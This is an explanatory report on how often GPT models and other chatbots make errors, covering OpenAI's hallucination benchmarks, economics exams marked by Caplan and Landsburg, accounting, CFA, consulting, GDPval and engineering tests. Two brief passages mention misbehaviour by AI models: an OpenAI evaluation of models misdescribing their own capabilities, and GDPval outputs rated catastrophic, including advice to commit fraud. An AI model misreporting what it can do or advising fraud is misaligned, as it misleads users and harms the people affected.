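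The last two columns differ so much because a long answer has more chances to contain an error. If an answer makes seven claims, each with an independent 1.1% chance of being false, the chance of at least one false claim is 1 − 0.989⁷, or 7.5%. Readers who rely on whole answers need this per-answer rate, though a company can truthfully advertise the 1.1% rate per claim.

The prompts resembled real ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI used another AI model with web access to mark the answers. Automated marking makes it practical to check thousands of responses, but any mistakes by the marking model affect the error rate.

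### GPT-6 and a figure that moved

When GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark". GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) two months earlier, scored 12.2%.

These rates seem to measure how often a model makes false claims about what it can do, and are probably not rates of factual error. OpenAI listed the benchmark under alignment, its heading for whether a model behaves as intended, and described a "capability-hallucination evaluation" in the same part of the announcement. It also wrote that Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misdescribe its own capabilities, and 12.2% is about three times 4.2%.

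The numbers also changed after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement. Astra's rate went from 4.2% to 2% within three hours and later returned to 4.2%. Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version, the software around it and the run. A variation of that size is most of a 4.2% rate. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card gave "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items.

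OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's current test of factual errors, which is separate from the earlier ones. The test replays conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error, and measures how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the reported one. Astra did substantially better than Sol on both measures, especially at the fastest settings. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually error-prone, so the rates are much higher than in normal use.

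The choice of conversations also favours newer models. Each contains a mistake by an older model, so a new model that is equally unreliable, but on different questions, would look like an improvement. OpenAI lists the same test in the cards for later releases, including *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

Early user reports on GPT-6.2 were mixed at best. Developers who tried it complained of instability and more hallucinations despite its high benchmark scores, according to *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), a launch-day article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园. First-day impressions are weak evidence, but these came from outside OpenAI.

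### From a general test to professional work

A company's own tests are good for comparing two of its models. OpenAI can give both models the same thousands of prompts and mark the answers in the same way, which few outside teams have the resources to do. The results are much less useful for estimating how often either model will be wrong in a particular job.

According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, which collects published claims, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance. That reduction is hard to use without GPT-5.3 Instant's rate. The figure also combines three fields, so the gain could be large in one and absent in another.

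The test conditions can also differ from those a professional works under. OpenAI notes under the Astra results that scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result across the model's thinking settings, and that the ordinary ChatGPT product may give slightly different output. An accountant using the chat window at its default setting may therefore not get the performance in the table.

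Exams are also an imperfect test of professional work. Martínez notes that the Uniform Bar Exam covers general principles, not the law of any one state, and that practising lawyers' work is unlike answering multiple-choice questions. OpenAI has since built tests closer to real work, including one on health conversations and one on occupational tasks.

Counting false claims can also understate the damage that one mistake does. Suppose a tax calculation has 20 steps and ChatGPT gets one of them wrong. Its error rate per claim is 5%, but the final tax bill is wrong.

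## Economics exams given to both versions in spring 2023

OpenAI's exam table included only AP grades for economics. In spring 2023, two American professors gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more demanding exams that they had written for their own students. On Bryan Caplan's exam at George Mason University, the grade rose from a D to an A. On Steven Landsburg's exam at the University of Rochester, GPT-3.5 scored zero and GPT-4 scored just above zero.

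### Caplan's labour economics midterm

In January 2023, Caplan's *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D* reported that GPT-3.5 scored 31 out of 100 on the midterm his students had taken the previous autumn. Caplan had predicted a C-. The exam has six true-or-false statements, each worth 2 points for the verdict and 8 for the explanation, and two short essays worth 20 points each.

Three months later, a reader named Collin Gray gave GPT-4 the same exam. It earned 73 points, the fourth-highest mark in the class, according to Caplan's *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who had a bet with Caplan about such exams, ran GPT-4 separately and marked the answers himself. He reports in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that he tried to copy Caplan's strict grading style and gave it 66 points.

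| Question (maximum points) | GPT-3.5, marked by Caplan | GPT-4, marked by Caplan | GPT-4, separate run, marked by Barnett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cuts and labour demand (10) | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Krugman on productivity and jobs (10) | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Licensing of car mechanics (10) | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Landsburg on open borders (10) | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Credit markets and staying in education (10) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
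| IQ and the return to college (10) | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Inflation and the minimum wage (20) | 6 | 17 | 8 |
| Immigration and productivity (20) | 7 | 15 | 9 |
| **Total (100)** | **31** | **73** | **66** |

GPT-3.5 lost 69% of the points and GPT-4 lost 27% on an exam that Caplan marks hard and grades on a curve. On his scale, 60 of the 100 points earn an A, 45 a B, 35 a C and 25 a D. Caplan did not publish the class average, but the scale suggests that a typical student loses about half the points, which would put GPT-3.5 well below average. The percentages are not error rates, because an answer can lose points without being wrong. On the power cuts question, GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict but lost 6 of the 10 points because its explanation left out most of the reasoning.

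The true-or-false verdicts give an error rate in the ordinary sense. GPT-3.5 got four of the six wrong, more than the three expected from guessing. GPT-4 got two wrong in Gray's run and one wrong in Barnett's. Six verdicts are too few for a precise rate. GPT-4 outscoring GPT-3.5 on all eight questions, whichever marker's scores are used, is stronger evidence of improvement. If each question were a coin toss between the two versions, that would happen about once in 256 exams.

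In the minimum wage essay, Caplan asked what would happen to low-skilled workers if inflation stayed high and the government never raised the minimum wage. Inflation reduces the real value of a fixed minimum wage. If that minimum is above the market wage, employers hire more people as it loses value. Workers who already have jobs lose some real pay, and people who couldn't find work gain. GPT-3.5 recognized that the minimum would fall in real terms but wrongly concluded that employers would want fewer workers. GPT-4 got both effects right but lost three points for writing that demand for labour would rise, when employers would only move along an unchanged demand curve.

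In Barnett's run, GPT-4 made the same mistake and added that automation might cancel out the new jobs. Barnett gave this answer 8 points out of 20, while Caplan gave 17 to the answer from his own run. The gap reflects both how strict each marker was and how GPT-4's answers varied between runs. For example, GPT-4 called the credit markets statement false in one run and true in the other.

Readers of Caplan's blog, Bet On It, offered other explanations for the score. One pointed out that two of the perfect marks were for recalling what Krugman and Landsburg had written, which gives a language model an advantage over a student. Replacing those two marks with the average mark on the other true-or-false questions gave a score of 63.5, still an A. Another looked at the licensing question, where Caplan's answer is that mechanics' wages will "definitely" rise because licensing reduces the number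 of mechanics. GPT-4 repeatedly answered that other factors might intervene. When the reader changed "definitely" to "almost certainly", GPT-4 gave the correct answer and the correct reason.

### A new exam to rule out leakage

When Caplan saw the 73, he first suspected that GPT-4's training data included his January post, which contained the questions and model answers. Friends assured him that it did not, but he checked anyway with a midterm for a course he had never taught before, Economic Problems and Public Policies. Caplan (2023) reported on 3 April, in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, that GPT-4 earned 74 points out of 90, above the 50 needed for an A and more than any student.

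One of the six questions needed a calculation. In it, strict measures in a pandemic would cut the loss from 1,000,000 years of life to 200,000, but would lower everyone's quality of life by 1% for a year. The task was to find how large the population must be before the measures do more harm than good. The measures save 800,000 years of life and take away the equivalent of 0.01 years per person, so the answer is 80 million. GPT-4 got full marks.

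GPT-4 is very unlikely to have memorised an answer key to the new exam, but it may have already seen some of the arguments, because two questions asked for ones Caplan had made himself, one of them in a published essay. Bet On It readers also found this exam easier than the first and said it mostly tested whether a student could paraphrase Caplan. The grading of a question on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, supports their complaint. Caplan took off five points, partly because GPT-4 had not said that the real purpose of a basic income experiment is to convince its supporters that the policy is misguided. An economist with other politics might have given those points. GPT-3.5 did not sit the new exam, so the result can't be used to measure the gain between versions.

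### What Caplan had bet

After ChatGPT's D, Caplan thought the excitement about AI looked like mass hysteria and estimated that at least 95% of new technologies disappoint. *AI Bet!* gives the terms of his bet with Barnett, who wins $500 if an AI gets an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. An A- counts as an A, and the AI takes each exam once. Caplan marks the exams, but Barnett can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok.

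The March result changed Caplan's mind about exams. He had expected perhaps a C in 2023 and a B three years later, and he wrote that "base rates have clearly failed me". He did not concede the bet, because he thought he still had a 10 to 15% chance of winning by luck. Barnett was also cautious, since GPT-4 had cleared the line for an A by only six points in his own marking. In *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024), the forecasting site Metaculus counted more than 20 public bets by Caplan and no losses as of March 2024, so he had evidently not paid out by then. The deadline is two years away.

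Caplan's change of mind did not extend to the economy. He wins a later bet, described in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, if world output neither quadruples nor halves from its 2024 level by the end of 2044.

### Landsburg's nine questions

Landsburg gave ChatGPT nine questions from recent final exams in his second-year course. It scored 0 out of 90, as he reported in *ChatGPT fails economics* (2023), posted on 4 April on his blog The Big Questions. Commenters suggested he was using the old version, and one with a subscription ran the questions through GPT-4. It scored 4 out of 90, with two points on each of two questions, and Landsburg published the marks in *GPT-4 Fails Economics*. His students' median is around 75%.

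In one question, apples and pears sell at the same price, but a monopolist supplies the apples and a competitive industry supplies the pears. A shopper who likes both equally and cares about social gain must choose one. GPT-4 chose the pear, explaining that competitive markets are efficient and that monopolies produce too little. Landsburg gave this answer zero. Both statements are in the textbooks, but the shopper should choose the apple. Competition pushes the price of a pear down to what the last pear cost to produce, while a monopolist charges more than the last apple cost to produce. If both fruits sell for $1, the pear used up $1 of resources and the apple used up less, perhaps 60 cents. Since the shopper likes both equally, buying the apple leaves society better off.

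Caplan's minimum wage essay and Landsburg's question both depend on first-year theory. A student who applies the standard account correctly earns most of the points on the essay. On Landsburg's question, the standard conclusion about monopoly leads to the wrong fruit, and a student has to work out the cost of this particular purchase to answer correctly. This difference helps explain how GPT-3.5 could outscore most students on the college economics test that Geerling and colleagues gave it, then score nothing on Landsburg's question.

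The marking also accounts for some of the gap. Caplan gave GPT-4 3 points out of 10 on the licensing question although its verdict was wrong. Landsburg gave no credit for steps that students should know before the course begins, even when he thought they were correct. Neither professor marked the other's exam, so nobody knows how many of its 73 points GPT-4 would have kept under Landsburg's rules. An exam on which both versions score close to zero is also a poor measure of the improvement between them.

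### Objections to both exams

Each exam was graded by one person who knew that a machine had written the answers, and each version answered the eight or nine questions once. Caplan acknowledged that his grading wasn't blind. Bet On It readers added that his students, unlike the model, had sat through the lectures and knew what he wanted. Landsburg's students had an even larger advantage, because he trains them through a lot of homework to look for the interesting reading of a question.

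Landsburg argued at length with his commenters, who found problems with several questions. In one, 100 people queue each day for raspberries at a controlled price, and the government starts giving them free coffee that costs $1 a cup and is worth 75 cents to each of them. GPT-4 put the social cost at $25. Landsburg's answer was $100, because the coffee makes queuing more attractive, so people arrive earlier or the line grows until the extra waiting cancels the benefit. He conceded to commenters that $25 is correct if nobody expects the coffee, but he thought it was more natural to read the policy as permanent, and it probably is.

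His answer key also contained mistakes. A question about a grocery monopoly asked how many of a town's 20 families would leave when prices rose. Landsburg answered four, based on a monopoly price of $4. A commenter pointed out that the profit-maximising price is $7.50, and Landsburg corrected it. At that price, by Landsburg's own method, each family loses about $45 a month in benefit from its groceries. No family would pay more than $25 a month to live in the town, so all 20 would leave.

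He also overlooked mistakes by GPT-4. It valued a fence around an amusement park at $216.61, and he gave it two points for recognising that an entry fee can capture what visitors would have paid above the ticket price. On his assumptions, the fence is worth about $2.16. Marking mistakes aside, GPT-4 still made an elementary error when it set the grocery monopolist's price equal to its cost. But a second marker would probably have caught the marking mistakes.

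Better prompts raised the score on some questions. One commenter on The Big Questions told GPT-4 to consider only this particular purchase of fruit and to calculate step by step, and it chose the apple, with correct reasoning, twice in a row. Landsburg suspected that it had copied his post, but the commenter had not given it web access. He was "mildly" impressed, but objected that a policymaker needs the right answer without knowing which hint to give. Another commenter reran a question on whether inelastic demand for petrol makes collusion between oil companies more likely. GPT-4 had answered yes the first time and now correctly answered no. Landsburg still gave it zero because it had missed that colluding firms would have raised the price until demand stopped being inelastic.

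### Later models

A year later, Tabarrok, the appeal judge in Caplan's bet, gave Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus some of Landsburg's questions. It made the same mistake about the fruit (*Claude 3 Opus Also Fails Steve Landsburg’s Economics Exam*, Marginal Revolution, 2024). It reached the right answer after several rounds of leading questions, but Tabarrok thought such prompting was of little use to anyone who didn't already know the answer.

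In December 2024 the economist Tyler Cowen called o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, a very good economist and challenged readers to stump it. Scott Sumner, a specialist in monetary economics, responded on Econlib that "o1 is not a good economist", but he had been unable to find o1 and had tested a cheaper mini model. His first example was a question about what happens to the quantity of oil produced and consumed if the price rises and the market stays in equilibrium. The answer depends on the cause, because stronger demand raises the quantity and reduced supply lowers it. The mini model answered that consumption would fall and production would rise, which can't happen in equilibrium. Commenters gave o1 the same question and it answered correctly, and Sumner added a note to say so.

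His second piece of evidence did come from o1. Cowen had asked it for an essay on why inflation is hard to predict and why economists have therefore rejected monetarism, the view that the money supply drives prices. Sumner thought the essay was mostly padding. He called its claim that measures of the money supply had once predicted inflation dependably false, and he thought it left out a crucial factor, the interest that central banks now pay on reserves. This was one expert's opinion of one essay in his own specialty, and Cowen's prompt had dictated the conclusion. When a commenter asked o1 to argue both sides of a similar question, Sumner thought the result was better than many economics students would produce.

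Neither Caplan nor Landsburg appears to have published marks for a GPT-5 or GPT-6 model. Newer tests take other forms, such as *LemonadeBench* (2026), which examines models' economic intuition in simple markets, so their scores don't extend the series begun by the two exams. Economists have moved on to asking whether AI can do their jobs. Goldsmith-Pinkham's *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?* (2026), a lecture given at Emory University in November, addressed that question. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, had already said that he would choose current AI systems over 20 of the council's staff, "somewhat regretfully and sadly". He writes in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026) that the reaction was generally negative, including from friends and former colleagues.

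## Accounting exams and business tasks, from 2023

The economics grades depended heavily on the one professor who marked each exam. Eulerich, Sanatizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is it All Hype?*, avoided that problem by using only multiple-choice questions, which need no judgement to mark. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on questions from four professional accounting exams, then gave GPT-4 two kinds of help and measured how much each improved its results.

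### Four exams and four set-ups

The best known of the four exams is the Certified Public Accountant (CPA) exam, which accountants must pass for an American licence. The others are for management accountants (CMA), internal auditors (CIA) and enrolled agents (EA), who represent taxpayers before the US tax authority. Together the exams have 12 parts. The real papers are not public, so the team took questions from revision courses, using a German translation for the CIA exam. They drew a random sample of 150 to 300 questions for each part, leaving out any with images or tables.

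In the first two set-ups, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered without help. In the third, GPT-4's prompt also contained ten sample questions. Eulerich and colleagues call this "training", but it does not change the model. In the fourth, GPT-4 also reasoned step by step and could use a calculator and web search. The team used the March 2023 snapshots of both models with randomness set to zero.

| Set-up | Accuracy | Error rate | Points gained | Share of remaining errors removed |
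|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 53.1% | 46.9% | | |
| GPT-4 | 69.6% | 30.4% | 16.5 | 35% |
| GPT-4 with ten examples | 76.2% | 23.8% | 6.6 | 22% |
| GPT-4 with examples, reasoning and tools | 85.1% | 14.9% | 8.9 | 37% |

The paper's abstract gives these gains as percentages, but they are percentage points. GPT-3.5's 53.1% is close to the 56.5% that Wood and colleagues found on class exams.

The error rate fell 32 points, from 47% to 15%. About half of that (16.5 points) came from moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and the rest came from help that only GPT-4 received. The tools removed a slightly larger share of the remaining errors than the change of model did. A 2025 review that compares ChatGPT's errors across fields repeats the 47% and 15% figures, but someone who pasted exam questions into GPT-4 in spring 2023 should have expected an error rate nearer 30%.

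Each set-up covered at least 1,800 questions, so each average has a margin of error of about 2 points, and all three gains are too large to be due to chance. A single exam part with 150 questions has a margin of about 7 points, so a gain of 6 or 7 points on one part could easily be due to chance.

GPT-3.5 was tested without the examples or the tools, so the gap between the two versions with equal help is unknown. It might well have been smaller, since examples helped GPT-3.5 more than GPT-4 in a similar test on finance questions, described below.

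### How the calculator and search worked

The last set-up uses a method called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. The prompt instructs the model to write down what information it needs, name a tool and give its input. Ordinary software then runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. Based on the result, the model either names another tool or gives its answer.

In the example that Eulerich and colleagues print, GPT-4 is asked how many euros $45,134 is worth. It writes that it needs the exchange rate and requests a web search, which returns a short table of conversions. It takes a rate of 0.905704 euros to the dollar from the table and sends the multiplication to the calculator, which returns 40,878.04. GPT-4 chooses the steps and reads the table but does no arithmetic itself.

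Calculation was one of GPT-3.5's main weaknesses in accounting. The CPA revision course divides its questions into those that test memory and understanding and those that require applying a rule to a case. The newer model and the ten examples helped about equally with both kinds, while the tools helped much more with the second kind.

The search tool was less reliable and did not always find anything useful. Eulerich and colleagues also noticed, but did not measure, that GPT-4 more often admitted to guessing or said it didn't know when it worked in this way.

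### Results by exam

Without help, GPT-3.5 failed all 12 parts. Its error rate ranged from 32.0% on the third part of the internal auditors' exam to 62.7% on the part of the enrolled agent exam about individuals' taxes. GPT-4 did better on every part, by 9.2 to 24.7 points. It passed five parts without help, including all three for internal auditors. With the ten examples, it passed both management accounting parts, but it needed the tools to pass all parts of the CPA and enrolled agent exams.

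SF Magazine, a trade magazine for management accountants, reported that neither version passed any of the exams without help, but this overlooks the internal auditors' exam. It also reported that unaided GPT-4 got 18% wrong on the CPA exam's auditing part, although its average error rates on the CPA and CMA exams were above 30%.

Steinhardt (2023) reported in *Latest Version of ChatGPT Passed a Practice CPA Exam*, citing an early draft of the paper, that GPT-4's average error rate across the four parts of the CPA exam was 32.2% without help, 25.6% with ten examples and 15.7% with reasoning added. The pass mark was 75%, so GPT-4 narrowly failed with ten examples. It passed the CMA exam with about 72%, because that exam's pass mark was lower.

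With examples and tools to help it, GPT-4 got 8.5% wrong in auditing, 14.3% in business concepts, 18% in tax and regulation and 22% in financial accounting. Steinhardt published these results beside GPT-3.5's error rates, which were 54%, 52%, 61% and 65% in the same order. The GPT-3.5 figures came from a separate experiment by the trade paper Accounting Today, in which the model had no help. The gap between the two sets of results therefore reflects the examples, the tools and a different set of questions as well as the change of model.

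*A Scoping Review of ChatGPT Research in Accounting and Finance* (Dong, Stratopoulos and Wang, 2024) reports that studies have shown ChatGPT-4 "can pass various professional exams", including the CPA, but that summary does not mention the help the model needed.

The multiple-choice format probably inflates both versions' scores. GPT-3.5 had done worst on worked problems in the earlier accounting test, and Eulerich and colleagues left these out because they take too long to mark. They also point out that they did not test actual accounting work, such as preparing a tax return or closing a company's books at year-end.

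### Investment analysts' exams

The Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) qualification for investment professionals has three exams. Level I has separate multiple-choice questions, Level II has questions about written cases, and Level III has both case questions and questions that require written answers. The multiple-choice questions have three options, so guessing gives an error rate of 67%.

*Can GPT models be Financial Analysts?* (Callanan, Mbakwe and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven mock CFA exams from Levels I and II. Without help, GPT-3.5 got 41.2% of Level I questions wrong and GPT-4 got 26.8% wrong. On Level II, the error rates were 53.4% and 42.6%. Giving the models ten worked examples cut Level I errors by 3.6 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 1.4 for GPT-4, narrowing the gap between them from 14.4 to 12.2 points.

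Two years later Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, repeated the test with 980 newer questions and added GPT-4o and GPT-5. These are the error rates without worked examples or step-by-step instructions:

| CFA exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level I | 41.1% | 26.7% | 20.0% | 3.9% |
| Level II | 56.2% | 44.3% | 28.4% | 5.7% |
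| Level III, multiple choice | 45.5% | 40.2% | 36.4% | 26.5% |
| Level III, written (points lost) | 55.6% | 42.2% | 37.2% | 28.2% |

The Level I figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are within 0.1 points of the 2023 results, even though the questions were different. On Level I, GPT-4 made about 35% fewer errors than GPT-3.5, the same reduction as on the accounting exams. The reduction was 21% on Level II and 12% on the Level III multiple-choice questions. The pattern is similar for GPT-5, which made almost no errors on the first two levels but lost more than a quarter of the points on the third.

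Step-by-step prompting lowered GPT-4's error rate by less than 1 point on Level I and by 4 points on Level II in 2023, but by 7.6 and 14.2 points in 2025. Callanan and colleagues examined the Level I questions that a model answered correctly without step-by-step prompting but incorrectly with it. In at least half of these cases, the model lacked a fact or misunderstood a concept, wrote the mistake down and then reasoned from it. In others, the reasoning was right but the model chose the wrong letter. They suspected that their software sometimes made the model choose its answer before it had reasoned, which could explain part of the difference from 2025.

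In 2023, GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 on the Level II economics and portfolio management questions. In economics, GPT-4 got 58% wrong and GPT-3.5 got 33%, but there were only about 12 questions, so the gap amounts to three answers. Similarly, on 12 Level III questions about measuring investment performance, GPT-5 got nine wrong when reasoning step by step, as many as GPT-3.5, while GPT-4 got four wrong.

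The hardest subject for the newer models was professional ethics, where GPT-5 made 4 of its 13 errors on Level II. In one question, an analyst and his supervisor built an investment model in their own time and offered it to their employer, which didn't need it. They then accepted another firm's offer for it and told their employer. GPT-5 answered that both broke the rules because they accepted the money without first getting written consent. According to the answer key, they did nothing wrong because they kept their employer informed. GPT-5 made no errors on quantitative methods, the kind of question that gave GPT-3.5 trouble in accounting.

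The CFA Institute does not publish its pass marks, so both studies estimated them. The 2023 paper based its estimates partly on candidates' reports on Reddit. The Level III written scores are also less certain than the rest, because another OpenAI model, o4-mini, marked them. Patel and colleagues warn that automated markers tend to favour longer answers.

### Accounting under Austrian rules

A correct multiple-choice answer can come with a poor explanation. Washington State University's *ChatGPT errors show it cannot replace finance professionals, yet* describes a study of more than 10,000 answers that ChatGPT and two rival models gave to financial licensing questions. The models did well at choosing multiple-choice answers but worse at more nuanced tasks.

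In *ChatGPT as digital accounting assistant* (2025), an Austrian team had experts rate GPT models' written answers to accounting tasks. The 480 prompts covered four kinds of task, six models, two ways of prompting and two sets of accounting rules, the International Financial Reporting Standards, which companies use in many countries, and Austria's national rules.

The choice of model strongly affected accuracy, and newer models were right more often. The highest accuracy was 77%, an error rate of 23%. The models did noticeably worse under Austrian rules, which the team attributed to there being less Austrian material in the training data. This explanation is plausible but hard to check because OpenAI does not publish the data. It also suggests that error rates from American exams are too low for accountants in small countries.

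The models did worst on calculations that follow a fixed rule, which are routine for a human accountant. The prompting method made little difference overall, though with only 480 prompts across so many combinations, the Austrian study could have missed a small effect. In the American study, giving GPT-4 ten examples removed about a fifth of its remaining errors, but those questions had a fixed set of options.

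### What happened when consultants used GPT-4

An exam tests the model alone, while in business a person usually reads the answer before acting on it. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues compared consultants at Boston Consulting Group who could use GPT-4 with others who worked without it.

According to Eulerich and colleagues' summary of the experiment, consultants using GPT-4 finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality on tasks that suited the model. Consultants who were initially below average improved by 43%, and those above average improved by 17%.

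Dell'Acqua's team also chose one task they expected to be beyond GPT-4. The consultants had to advise a company's chief executive on which brand to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the notes contained details that changed the answer. Using GPT-4 roughly doubled the error rate, from about 16% to between 30% and 40%.

Eulerich and colleagues write that consultants were "19% less likely" to be correct, but the gap is 19 percentage points. The result comes from one task chosen for its difficulty, so it isn't a typical error rate for consultants using GPT-4. It does show that a skilled person checking the answer does not always catch a mistake, since the consultants could solve the problem themselves and many who had GPT-4's help still got it wrong.

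### OpenAI's test of professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a much broader test of business work. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy, with at least 30 for each occupation. People with an average of 14 years' experience in the occupation wrote the tasks from their own work. A task comes with the files a professional would use, such as spreadsheets, and requires a finished product. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

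The main results are based on 220 of the tasks. Other experts from the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which, and said which was better. The standard is therefore an experienced human's work rather than an answer key. The judges may sometimes have recognised a model by its style, since OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes.

| Model | Win rate against the professional | Time compared with working unaided |
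|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 times as fast |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 times as fast |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 times as fast |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 times as fast |

The last column assumes that a professional lets the model try once, checks the result, and does the whole task again if it isn't good enough. If *M* is the model's time, *R* the time to review, *H* the professional's own time and *w* the win rate, the expected time is

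M + R + (1 − w)H

A professional needed 404 minutes on average, and a review took 109 minutes. With GPT-4o the expected time is about 464 minutes, an hour longer than without it, because seven out of eight attempts fail the check. With GPT-5 it is about 360 minutes, a saving of 44. GPT-5 itself needs less than five minutes, but the saving is small because most of the time is spent checking and redoing the work. Patwardhan and colleagues note that the calculation does not account for catastrophic mistakes.

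A usable report can lose to a better one, so a lost comparison is not necessarily an error. To find out how bad the losses were, the team asked more experts to rate a sample of the GPT-5 products that lost. The most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% were rated bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In 23% of cases, the new raters preferred GPT-5's version, unlike the first judges.

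If the sample is typical of the 61% of comparisons that GPT-5 lost, about 18% of all its products were unfit for use and about 2% were catastrophic. The experts did not rate the professionals' work on this scale, so it is unclear how much lower the human rate would be.

GPT-5 lost mainly because of poor formatting and made fewer calculation and accuracy errors than most of the other models. A prompt telling it to check its files for layout problems raised its win rate by 5 points. In a separate experiment, GPT-5 did worse when the prompts were cut to 42% of their original length, so that it had to work out where to find data and how to approach the task. Real requests from a manager are often closer to these short prompts than to the full ones. GDPval also excludes work that depends on talking to other people or using a company's own software.

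### GPT-6 and business work

OpenAI's later GPT-5 models did much better on the same test. In December 2025 the company reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking won or tied 70.9% of comparisons, up from about 39% for GPT-5. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes, a business news site.

OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of points lost therefore fell from 34.3% to 27.4%. Astra also needed about 40 minutes per task instead of 75.

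The closest thing to an accounting result is a customer story from OpenAI, *Basis completes a tax workbook 2x faster with GPT-6 Astra*. Basis, a start-up that builds software agents for accountants, reported that Astra finished a 50-tab tax workbook in half the time Sol took. Astra also scored about 20% higher on Basis's internal tests, but that figure can't be converted into a change in error rate without the original scores. OpenAI was already selling Astra to banks and investors for research and financial modelling through a product described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services*, dated 10 September 2026.

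Outside OpenAI, the research firm SemiAnalysis released a harder test in November 2026. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including finance, law, chip design and biology, and they are much harder than a bookkeeper's everyday questions. Even the best model scores just 12%. This is an average over all the fields, so the failure rate in finance alone could be quite different from 88%. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect the most capable models to earn the most money and deliberately left out ordinary sectors such as insurance and real estate.

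## Engineering exams, from 2023

Engineering exam questions often rely on circuit diagrams, sketches of beams and tables of material properties. In early 2023 ChatGPT couldn't accept images, even from GPT-4 subscribers, so researchers had to leave out many of the questions. Counting the omitted questions as errors can change the reported error rate more than switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

### An exam with no published pass mark

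American engineers usually take the Fundamentals of Engineering (FE) exam around graduation, as the first step towards a professional licence. It has 110 questions, mostly multiple choice, and lasts six hours. Each branch of engineering has its own version. Wrong answers carry no penalty, and candidates can look up data in the reference material supplied. After four years of work, engineers can take the harder Principles and Practice of Engineering (PE) exam, which has 80 questions.

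The council that runs both exams does not publish a pass mark. Naser, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI Chatbots Pass the Fundamentals of Engineering (FE)*, put the FE mark at about 60% to 70%, based on what engineers have long believed. If that is right, a candidate can miss 30% to 40% of the questions and still pass.

Naser and colleagues took civil and structural questions from the council's practice papers. *Performance of ChatGPT on the US Fundamentals of Engineering Exam* (Pursnani, Sermet and Demir, 2023) used an unpublished environmental engineering practice exam that University of Iowa lecturers had put together. *ChatGPT & Mechanical Engineering* (Frenkel and Emara, 2023) used a mechanical engineering practice exam.

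| Exam | Questions used | GPT-3.5 error rate | GPT-4 error rate | Margin on the GPT-4 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental FE | 134 | 41% to 53% | 33.6% | 8 points |
| Civil FE | 79 | Not tested | 29.1% | 10 points |
| Mechanical FE | 47 | 48.9% | 23.4% | 12 points |
| Structural PE | 39 | Not tested | 53.8% | 16 points |

GPT-4 scored close to the supposed pass mark on all three FE exams, and the margins of error are too wide to tell whether it did better in one branch of engineering than another. It would almost certainly have failed the PE exam.

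### Environmental engineering: the effect of the prompt

GPT-4 got 45 of the 134 environmental questions wrong. When Pursnani and colleagues told it to explain each answer and choose the most suitable option, it got 33 wrong, an error rate of 24.6%. Without that instruction, it sometimes gave an answer that wasn't one of the options.

The GPT-3.5 baseline is a range because Pursnani and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo at five settings of temperature, which controls how random the answers are. The error rate was 44% at the least random setting, 53% in the middle, 41% one step further and 44% at the most random. They recommend the setting with the lowest rate, but such an uneven pattern looks more like chance. The variation also makes the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 uncertain, at about 7 percentage points against the best GPT-3.5 run and 19 against the worst.

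The team looked separately at 29 questions from the three most mathematical sections:

| Model | Wrong, original prompt | Wrong, refined prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Legacy (the older one) | 17 | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 4 |

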